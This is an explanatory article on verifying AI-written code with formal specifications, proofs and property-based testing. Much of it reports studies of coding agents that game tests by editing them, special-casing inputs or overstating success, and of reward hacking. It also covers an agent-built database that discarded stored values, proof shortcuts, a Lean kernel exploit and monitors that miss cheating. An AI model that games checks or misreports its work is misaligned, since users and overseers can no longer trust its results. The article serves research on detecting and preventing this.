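# Checking AI-generated code against formal specifications

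## What tests, specifications and proofs show about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what a precise description of its task requires. The field dates from the late 1960s, but for decades it was practical for only a few projects because experts had to write the proofs by hand. Language models now write more software than people can read, but they can also write proofs, which may make verification practical for more projects.

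A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, what a program must do. People can use one in several ways. In property-based testing, they run the program on many generated inputs and check a general rule each time. In verified code generation, a model produces the code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification. In proof-carrying code, a supplier ships the proof with the program, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

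### Why people cannot read it all

A coding agent is a language model that works through a software task in many steps, editing files and running commands. A developer might ask it to fix a crash on empty files, for example. The agent searches the project for the relevant code, changes it, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague traditionally reviews before anyone merges them into the shared code.

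Human review used to keep pace with new code because, as Osmani (2026) observed in *Agentic Code Review*, a senior engineer happened to read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is an extreme case. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company was then merging about 2,500 changes a day. By September it was merging over 30,000, according to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes a change, reading them all would take 625 people working eight hours every day.

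A merge count is a crude measure because it also rises when people split work into smaller pieces, and Anthropic sells the tool it is describing. An outside study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It estimates that AI tools up to autonomous agents have cumulatively increased saved changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%, and attributes the difference to later human steps that limit the gains. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* identifies those steps as verification, code review and security on the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

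Many organisations have responded by letting AI do the reviewing. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. (45% also named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but a vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so that figure deserves some caution.)

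It isn't clear that AI review relieves the pressure. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, and found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume. This result is only correlational, and the most overloaded teams may turn to AI review first. A more basic difficulty is that a reviewing model usually works from the same loose description of the task as the model that wrote the code, so both can misread it in the same way. A formal specification is a firmer standard to check the code against.

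### One function, two tests and a specification

Take a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. A programmer might write two unit tests for it, each of which runs the function on one fixed input and compares the result with one expected output:

- maximum([3, 1, 2]) should return 3
- maximum([2, 9, 4]) should return 9

Suppose the function goes through the list keeping track of the largest number so far, starting from 0, and updates it whenever it finds a larger one. It passes both tests, but given the list [−5, −2], it wrongly returns 0, which isn't in the list. This is a common beginner's mistake. A stranger program that returns 3 if the list begins with 3, and returns 9 otherwise, also passes both tests.

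A specification describes the right answer for every list at once. It has two parts. The precondition is what must hold of the input before the function runs: here, the list has at least one element. The postcondition is what must hold of the result afterwards, and for the maximum it needs two clauses:

- the result is in the list
- no element of the list exceeds the result

Each clause shuts out wrong programs that the other lets in.

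| Program | Passes both tests | Result always in the list | No element ever exceeds the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running best starts at 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Returns the first element | no | yes | no |
| Returns 3 or 9 | yes | no | no |
| Correct maximum | yes | yes | yes |

If the programmer forgets the first clause, the program that starts at 0 meets the specification, and so does one that finds the true maximum and adds a million. If the programmer forgets the second clause, a program can return the first element, or the smallest, and still meet the specification. A specification so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it is called vacuous.

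It is easy to leave out a clause. Teaching examples for Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier, often give only the second clause, as the course page *Setup & Installation* does in its exercise on finding the maximum of an array. This does no harm in a classroom, because the code beside the specification is sensible and the lesson is about something else. It would matter a good deal if an agent had to write the code and the specification were the only check on it. In *ALGOVERI*, a set of verification tasks on textbook algorithms, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a specification of sorting must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Without that clause, any sorted list would satisfy the specification.

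Together, the two clauses allow exactly one answer for each list. If two numbers both qualify, each is in the list and neither can exceed the other, so they are equal. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of one of the Dafny project's test files, includes this argument as a small theorem, which Dafny proves without help. The comment at the top of the file mistakenly calls the two postconditions preconditions. No verifier will detect this mistake, because comments have no formal meaning.

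The precondition can also cause problems. Without it, no program can meet the specification, because an empty list has no element to return. If it is too narrow, the specification is weak again. For example, if the precondition requires a list of exactly one element, a program that always returns the first element satisfies both clauses.

### How much a thousand random tests show

A specification is useful even without a proof. A programmer can generate random lists, run the function on each and check the output against the two clauses, without working out any expected answers by hand. But even a long run of passes shows little about whether the function always meets the specification.

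Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and each test draws its input independently at random. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so k tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^k. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate this probability for e = 0.0001 and k = 1,000. It is about 0.905, so a program that fails on one input in ten thousand passes a thousand random tests about nine times out of ten. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests, or roughly 3/e.

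The fraction e also depends on where the inputs come from. If the function that starts at 0 is tested on random lists of 20 numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, it fails only when all 20 are negative. This happens about once in a million lists, so the function will pass a thousand such tests with probability 0.999. But it would be wrong nearly every time on January temperatures from a weather station in northern Siberia, because nearly all of those lists contain only negative numbers.

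Chosen tests can do much better than random ones. A tester who thinks of trying a list of negative numbers finds this fault with a single test. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an expanded test suite for HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. About a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the expanded suite. But they object that chosen tests find only the faults somebody thought of. In Java's standard library, the binary search routine found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. For very large arrays, the sum overflowed (grew too big for the machine's integers). The fault survived for nearly a decade because no test used an array that large. Real projects have also merged incorrect patches that passed their tests.

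Tests are good evidence against the failures people expect, but weak evidence about the rest. A tester can try every input when there are only a few, but nobody can try every possible list of numbers.

### How a verifier covers every input

A verifier is a program that checks whether code meets a formal specification for every allowed input. Here is the maximum function in Dafny:

```
method Maximum(v: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
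  requires |v| > 0
  ensures m in v
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |v| ==> v[i] <= m
{
  m := v[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |v|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |v|
    invariant m in v
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> v[i] <= m
  {
    if v[n] > m { m := v[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The length of the list v is |v|, and its elements are v[0], v[1] and so on. The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs. The verifier uses them because it cannot trace the loop for every possible list.

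A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. In this function the important ones are that m is an element of the list and that none of the first n elements exceeds m. Without them, as *Setup & Installation* explains, Dafny has no account of what m stands for while the loop is under way. With them, the question about all lists breaks up into a few logical obligations:

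1. Before the first pass, m is v[0] and n is 1. The list is non-empty, so m is in it, and the first element does not exceed itself. The invariants hold.
2. Assume that the invariants hold and that n is still below |v|. If v[n] exceeds m, the function makes v[n] the new m, which is in the list and is larger than everything before it. If v[n] does not exceed m, nothing needs to change. Either way the invariants hold again once n has gone up by one.
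3. The loop stops when n is no longer below |v|. The first invariant keeps n from going past |v|, so the two are equal, and "none of the first n elements exceeds m" has become "no element exceeds m". That is the postcondition.

This argument follows the pattern of proof by induction. The verifier must also prove two smaller things. The first is that v[0] and v[n] exist whenever the code uses them, since Koenig and Leino's *Getting Started with Dafny* counts freedom from runtime errors as part of correctness. The second is that the loop ends, which it does because |v| − n shrinks by one on each pass and cannot drop below zero.

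Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, according to the lecture slides *Software Specification*. The tools then generate the obligations as formulas from the Boogie code, and an external solver, typically Z3, searches for values that would make an obligation false. If the solver can show that there are none, the obligation holds for every list. If the function had started with m at 0, the requirement that m be in the list would fail at step 1, with [−5] as a counterexample.

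A rejection does not show that the code is wrong. Without the last invariant, Dafny will reject this correct function, because step 3 no longer follows. A solver can also run out of time or stop without an answer, as Zhao and colleagues note, since no algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. Likewise, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a given specification. Amrollahi and colleagues answer that a proof checker has an easier task. It is given a proof for one particular program and only has to confirm that each step is valid. Some correct programs will never get a proof, but a sound checker should not accept an incorrect program.

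In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes the proof, usually with the help of tactics, which are commands that search for proof steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. However complicated a tactic is, it must produce a complete proof for the kernel to check, so Lean's developers say that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. Dafny users write less of the proof themselves but have to trust more code, including a solver that Zhao and colleagues describe as a massive software system with a known history of bugs.

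### What a proof takes for granted

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct without proving it. For the Dafny function, this includes the verifier, the solver, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the runtime system and the hardware. Lean has a smaller trusted base only for theorems about the program as written. Such a theorem requires trust in the kernel alone, but applying it to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out.

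Java's overflow fault shows how an assumption can hide an error. Amrollahi and colleagues list it among the bugs that a specification catches, but a specification catches it only if the verifier's integers behave like the machine's. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so Dafny would verify the faulty midpoint calculation, and the fault would appear when somebody rewrote the algorithm with 32-bit integers. Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, checks fixed-width integers instead. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason Verus is harder for models.

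The kernel can also contain errors. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) released version 4.32.2 to repair a fault that Ramana Kumar had discovered. The fault let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and hence of any statement. The usual defence is to use separately written checkers as well. One of them, nanoda, did not share the fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Such an attack takes deliberate effort, and a model that has merely confused two variables is unlikely to produce one by chance. The risk therefore depends on whether errors in the code are likely to be accidental or deliberate.

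### Mistakes, test-gaming and sabotage

Code can be wrong because of a mistake, such as starting the running best at 0. It can also be wrong because of test-gaming, which means making tests pass without accomplishing the task behind them. The program that returns 3 or 9 is a small example, and researchers have measured the same behaviour in real coding agents. A third cause is sabotage, where the author wants the program to fail. A saboteur might write a maximum function that is correct unless the list contains one particular 64-bit number. Even with single-element lists, random testing at a billion tests a second would need more than 1,700 years to have a 95% chance of hitting that number.

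A verifier with the full postcondition rejects all three programs because each returns a wrong result on some list. This check does not depend on the author's motives. However, it covers only what the specification states. The two clauses restrict only the returned number, so they would not rule out a function that took an hour to find it.

An agent has benign goals if it does not aim to harm its users or escape their control. Such an agent will not sabotage its code, but it can still make mistakes and take shortcuts. Amrollahi and colleagues give a reason to expect shortcuts even from well-meaning systems. The programs that pass a set of tests include all the correct ones and any wrong ones the tests fail to catch. Training that rewards passing can therefore teach a model to write programs that pass, whether or not they are correct.

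Models also take shortcuts in proofs. Zhao and colleagues found models adding a contradictory assumption to their code, which lets a verifier prove anything. Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain bugs, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and they treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these they recommend a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file, the tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, and in its strictest mode several independent kernels check the result. This seems a sensible default even for an agent with benign goals, because a proof that exploits the checker is worthless whatever the agent intended.

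Checking a program against a formal specification takes work and computer time. Somebody has to write the specification, and a person or a tool has to find the invariants. The first question for anyone considering such a check is whether it is worth doing even if the agent has no harmful goals and the check can catch only mistakes and test-gaming.

Writing the specification may now be the hard part. Lean can establish that a theorem has a proof, but its developers say it cannot check whether the theorem is the one somebody intended. Specification fidelity is how well a formal specification captures what the people who asked for the software wanted. Two short clauses capture this completely for the maximum of a list, but nobody has such a short and complete specification for a payroll system. Zhao and colleagues argue that human oversight should move from the details of the code to the specification.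 This will save work only if getting the specification right is easier than reading the code was.

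## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

The value of a stronger check depends partly on how often agents game the weaker one. This is hard to count because someone has to read each program that passes its tests to find out whether it is correct or games them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents tests that no correct program could pass.

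### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench draws on two existing sets of coding tasks: LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained algorithm puzzles, and SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. A language model altered each task's tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so if the task implies that f(2) is 4, the altered test requires 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so f(2) must be both 4 and 5. For the bug reports, the researchers also ran the project's real fix and an empty change against the altered tests, and discarded any alteration that either of them passed. This left 349 bug reports and 103 puzzles, each in both versions.

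The instructions told the agent to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests, so the correct score is zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug reports. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Agents cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

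Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the tests' inputs, gave different answers to the same call, or reported two different values as equal. The Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of methods.

Changes to the set-up made a large difference:

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
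| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | Bug reports | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | Bug reports | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Bug reports | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | Bug reports | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop if the tests conflicted with the specification. On the puzzles, the strictest instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Giving the agent the option to hand the task over reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

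Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them was a compromise. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing the tests, but it cannot stop an agent from writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases.

Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude models to read the transcripts and identify the cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug reports. In one case the monitor missed, the agent defended the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility".

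These rates come from tests that agents cannot pass by doing the task honestly. Most tests in ordinary projects are sound, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents game tests in daily use.

### Rates on ordinary tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked for the same behaviour on tasks that do have honest solutions. It uses the wider term reward hacking, which means getting a high score by any unintended means. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, was more than 43 times as high, which works out at 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

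One likely reason is that on RE-Bench the agent could read the entire scoring program. This made the scoring easier to bypass and may also have given the agent the idea of doing so. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder. It also says its counts may be far too low, because each of its two methods of finding cases missed some that the other found.

Figures from 2026 are higher on some tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collected them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI:

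- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. As METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes it, this benchmark asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder relative of SWE-bench. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
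- On METR's main suite of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model can do.
- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, examined transcripts of real coding sessions. It found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

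All of these models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The figures also measure different things. An agent that copies a known fix invalidates its benchmark result, but the fix may still be good and useful to someone with a broken program. The Transluce figure is the most relevant to ordinary users because it comes from real work sessions.

It isn't clear whether stronger models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among the GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found an exception among the Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests, suggests that stronger models cheat less.

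*SpecBench* also suggests that much of what looks like gaming is poor engineering. One generated program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. In a database task, for example, the code for each feature passed its own tests but did not share the information that a combined query needed.

### The database that stopped storing data

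*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, November 2026) describes an agent that made a database about six times faster by no longer storing the data. Lorica heard the story in a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Stoica's own group reports first-hand, in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026), that this happened while they were building a system called Jitskit.

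Jitskit uses agents to write a key-value store from scratch for one particular use. A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses that key to retrieve it. The agents revise the program over many rounds. In each round, tests check that it returns the right values and a benchmark measures its speed.

In this run, the speed suddenly rose sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a pseudo-random generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark computed each value from the key and a small seed instead of using real data. The agent's program kept a 16-byte seed for each key, discarded the value and recomputed it the same way on request. The recomputed values matched byte for byte, so the tests passed.

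The saving is large for the paper's example specification, which has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values would take up 25 GB, so most of them would have to be stored on a much slower disk, whereas the seeds would take up 4 GB. But a client who saved a customer's address in such a store would get back 100 bytes of noise instead of the address.

A short postcondition rules this program out. In simplified Dafny, it might look like this:

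```
ghost var contents: map<Key, Value>

method Upsert(k: Key, v: Value)
  modifies this
  ensures contents == old(contents)[k := v]

method Read(k: Key) returns (r: Option<Value>)
  ensures r == if k in contents
               then Some(contents[k]) else None
```

`Upsert` saves a value. The variable `contents` records what clients have saved. It is marked `ghost`, meaning it exists only for the proof, so the running program cannot read it. The first postcondition requires that saving v under k changes that entry and no other. The second requires a read to return whatever is now recorded under k, or nothing if there is no entry.

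To prove this, the author has to show how the program's real data determines `contents`. For the seed program, the claim would be that each recorded value equals the one generated from the stored seed. `Upsert` would have to keep that true for every value a client might save, and it cannot. For a given key, a 16-byte seed can produce at most 2^128 different values, but there are 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes. The verifier would reject the program, even though the specification never mentions storage. (It doesn't mention crashes either. A store that lost everything in a power cut would need a further clause to exclude it.)

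Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, trace the incident to two gaps. The requirement gap consists of anything people expect from the software but leave out of its specification. In this case, nobody had written that the store must keep arbitrary values. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. The test values were predictable, unlike those in real use.

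The first half of this diagnosis is open to question. Liu and colleagues give the correctness rule as get(k) = last_put(k), and their example specification says that a read returns the "last Upsert". If this rule covers every possible value, it already excludes the seed program. If the run that went wrong used similar wording, the requirement was adequate, but the tests checked it only on values the program could predict. The incident would then be a stronger argument for proof than Liu and colleagues suggest.

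To prevent shortcuts, the researchers made the test values unpredictable and added checks such as restarting the store. They also added an agent that inspects the code for shortcuts and writes new tests when it finds one. Without these safeguards, Claude Code running the same model took shortcuts on several of the same specifications. In one case, it truncated values to fit a fixed space.

### Why training teaches shortcuts

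Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the tests, this includes attempts that pass the tests without doing the task.

Suppose that on some hard tasks 1% of a model's attempts are correct, 4% pass by gaming the tests and 95% fail. In the simplest picture, training multiplies the chance of every passing attempt by the same factor until the failures disappear. The ratio of correct to gamed attempts stays at one to four, so the model ends up with 20% correct programs and 80% gamed ones. On easier tasks, where it starts with 60% correct and 1% gamed, the same process leaves about 98% of its programs correct. In this picture, a model learns shortcuts mainly where correct solutions are rare, although in real training shortcuts learned on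 one kind of task can carry over to another.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that four different base models all learned to game the tests during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Forbidding this in the prompt delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. The researchers had told the models about the loopholes beforehand, either in the prompt or in synthetic training documents. The result therefore shows that training will reinforce a shortcut the model knows about, but not how often a model finds one unaided.

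The evidence is mixed on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks began to cheat on harder variants. But Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. They suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which is harder to get in a difficult project.

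Something similar can happen without training. Jitskit's agents proposed a design, saw its score and tried again. Krentsel and colleagues point out that every failed test and benchmark result reveals a little more about what the evaluator rewards. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary bug reports from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

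### Bad goals, habits and unclear instructions

Researchers disagree about what test-gaming reveals about the agent. METR thinks the models seem "misaligned with the user's goals". Its best evidence is that o3 could often identify what the user wanted. After o3 took one shortcut, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

Telling o3 not to reward-hack hardly helped. On one RE-Bench task, o3 planned to reward-hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, according to a table that Rogero reproduces. The rate was still 80% when METR asked o3 not to cheat, 70% when METR asked it not to reward-hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences between these rates mean little, but the rate was high with every prompt.

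Still, an agent can know that a shortcut is unwelcome without wanting to harm anyone, and the cheating METR saw seems more like a habit than a plan. METR calls it "relatively benign". o3 described its shortcuts openly, even in code comments, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. METR also notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, so it takes the cheating there as a sign of what they learned in training.

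Krentsel and colleagues put more weight on what the instructions leave out. They argue that reward hacking requires neither deception nor intent, and that human engineers avoid it partly by filling gaps in a specification with common sense. In an example from Jitskit, an agent given a memory budget of 8 GB wrote a store that used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the start of testing. After Liu and colleagues added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. METR also found tasks on which o3 reliably judged its shortcuts to be what the user wanted.

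Unclear instructions explain some of the *ImpossibleBench* results well, especially the fall in GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the puzzles. But they cannot explain why GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting bug reports after being told to stop if the tests were wrong. The evidence best fits a habit learned in training, with the instructions affecting how often it appears. An agent could produce these results without having a harmful goal, so even agents with benign goals may often game tests.

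A habit of taking shortcuts that a model picks up from badly written tests could lead to worse behavior. In an Anthropic experiment that Rogero describes, models that learned to reward-hack also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were allowed reduced this effect, so how the model understands what it is doing seems to matter.

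### Whether a proof can be gamed

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, proposes proof as the solution. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he discusses a C compiler that Claude agents wrote, which he says hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He concedes that better tests would probably catch this case, but argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing. "A proof cannot be gamed", he writes, because it covers every input.

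The impossible tasks are a good test of this claim. Suppose a specification, rather than a test suite, required f(2) to be both 4 and 5. No program could satisfy it, so with a sound checker the agent could not pass, and the people in charge would soon learn that something was wrong. De Moura is right about this case, and the advantage over tests is large. Now suppose the specification contains the one-off error and requires only that f(2) be 5. A program that returns 5 in this one case satisfies it, and the proof is valid. The checker will therefore accept the program, even though the agent has done what the *ImpossibleBench* agents did.

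The database can go wrong in the same way. If `Upsert` has a precondition requiring v to be a value the benchmark would generate, the seed program meets the specification. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, a proof closes neither the requirement gap nor the model gap.

De Moura acknowledges that specifications can be wrong, but argues that proving exposes bad assumptions, because the proof gets stuck and somebody has to revise the specification. This works when the specification requires something the program doesn't do, but not when it requires too little. A missing clause leaves less to prove, so the proof is easiest when the specification is vacuous.

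An agent can exploit what a proof leaves out, as happened with the database engine GenDB-V. Agents wrote and formally verified the engine, and its developers reported that it was 22 to 61 times faster than two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) explains why ordinary query processing could not achieve this speedup. On one version of the benchmark, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to run all the queries, and moving the data through memory alone takes about 280 milliseconds. An engine that reads the data could therefore be at most about twice as fast as Umbra.

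The agents had prepared special data structures for individual queries while loading the data. In a plainer mode, where the code ran only about three times faster, it relied on knowledge of how the benchmark generates its data, such as that customer k is always in row k − 1. The code does check whether this knowledge holds, so the answers can be right and the proof sound. But the speedup, which was the selling point, would presumably not carry over to a company's own data. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) distinguishes between a proof, which establishes that the specified behaviour is preserved, and a benchmark, which measures whether the program is faster and which agents can still game.

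A formal proof can fail to establish the intended claim even when nobody is trying to cheat. Researchers compared the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the written argument. Lorica reports that at one point the Lean version made a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result. The researchers concluded that Lean had not checked the argument as written, not that the written proof was wrong.

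Proof therefore moves the gap that an agent can exploit from the tests to the specification. De Moura and *The Specification Spectrum* disagree about how hard a specification is to write, and neither offers a measurement. De Moura thinks that writing one is easier than writing an optimised implementation. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a specification is harder to write than code, at least line for line, because programmers normally work out what they want while they write the code, but must work it all out in advance to write a specification.

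It helps to keep the specification where the agent cannot change it, as Lean's comparator does with theorems. An agent that can edit the specification can add a convenient precondition, just as the Claude models edited inconvenient tests. An agent can still write special cases for read-only tests, but these don't help against a read-only specification and a sound verifier unless the specification allows them.

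## Agents that test code against general properties

Special cases also help much less against property-based tests, because the inputs change from run to run. The database that stopped storing data would almost certainly fail the first time a test saved an arbitrary 100-byte value and read it back. Such a test needs no proof, but someone has to find the right rule and describe the inputs. The developers of Hypothesis, a Python testing library, say in *A Claude Code command for Hypothesis* that finding the rule is often the trickiest part. Coding agents can now attempt both tasks.

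### How Hypothesis finds and shrinks a failing input

Here is a Hypothesis test for the maximum function:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_maximum(xs):
    m = maximum(xs)
    assert m in xs
    assert all(x <= m for x in xs)
```

The first line is the precondition, which describes the inputs as lists of at least one integer. Such a description is called a strategy in Hypothesis. The two assertions are the two clauses of the postcondition. By default, Hypothesis runs the test on 100 generated inputs, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

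Suppose the function wrongly starts its running best at 0, and Hypothesis generates [−7, −312, −40]. The function returns 0, which isn't in the list, so the test fails. Hypothesis then shrinks the input, looking for a simpler one that also fails. It might drop the last two numbers and find that [−7] still fails, then move the remaining number towards zero until it reaches [−1], which fails too. But [0] passes, and the strategy doesn't allow an empty list, so Hypothesis reports [−1]. The programmer can see at once that the problem involves negative numbers.

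Hypothesis simplifies the failing list by working on the sequence of random choices that produced it, rather than on the list itself, as MacIver and Donaldson (2020) explain in *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*. It simplifies that sequence, generates a new input from it and runs the test again. Every simpler input therefore comes from the same strategy and obeys the same constraints. This is useful for inputs such as database queries, where cutting out a piece of the text would often leave a query the database can't parse.

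### Kinds of property

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that writes Hypothesis tests for Python packages (*Agentic Property-Based Testing*, 2025). Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent on compilers, databases and other large programs. The first two examples below come from the original study and the other two from the later one.

| Kind of property | Example | Fault the agent found |
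|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Samples from a Wald distribution are never negative | The numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative samples |
| Round trip | Splitting a dictionary into chunks and joining them restores it | An Amazon package repeated the first chunk |
| Agreement with a reference program | The job scheduler cronie lists the same times as a simple model of its manual | cronie listed a job on the wrong day |
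| Relation between two runs | A function returns the same value with and without a certain attribute | The Clang compiler crashed |

For cronie, the agent wrote its own reference program, a 92-line Python model of the manual. The manual's rules imply that a job marked `*/2` in the day-of-week field runs every second day from Sunday, so it should not run on a Monday, but cronie's listing included midnight on Monday. A reference program can be slow and plain because it only has to give the right answers on test inputs. It also determines the whole output, whereas an invariant excludes only some wrong results. Round-trip tests can be weak too, since an encryption function that returns its input unchanged passes if the decryption function does the same.

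Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 of the agent's tests and found that 54% mainly checked a condition on a single result, including results the test itself computed. Another 41% compared two runs or two implementations. Only 3.5% were round-trip tests.

### An agent that looks for bugs in Python packages

The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code. Given a Python file, module or function, it works through six steps:

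1. It works out what kind of target it has.
2. It reads the source code, the documentation and related files.
3. It proposes properties. The prompt allows only those that the code claims to have, in its documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The agent also reads the code that calls a function, to learn which inputs the function expects.
4. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties. If it can't describe the valid inputs exactly, it should miss some rather than include invalid ones.
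5. It runs the tests. After a failure, it asks whether the failure is repeatable, whether the input is realistic and whether the code really claims the property. If the alarm was false, it revises the test. After a pass, it asks whether the test checked anything worthwhile.
6. It reports any bug it believes to be genuine, with the test, the shrunk input, a short script that reproduces the bug and, if possible, a patch.

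Checking the passes in step 5 is worthwhile. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by the same researchers, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, and the test then exposed a bug. But it missed the same flaw in one of the published bug reports, which contains a test that could not have failed as written.

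Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of these and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The two reviewers also agreed only weakly before they discussed their verdicts, so validity was hard to judge even for people who had built the tool.

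One of the valid bugs was in aws-lambda-powertools, a package of helper functions for programs on Amazon's cloud. The function `slice_dictionary` should split a dictionary into chunks of a given size:

```python
def slice_dictionary(data, chunk_size):
    for _ in range(0, len(data), chunk_size):
        yield {key: data[key]
               for key in itertools.islice(data, chunk_size)}
```

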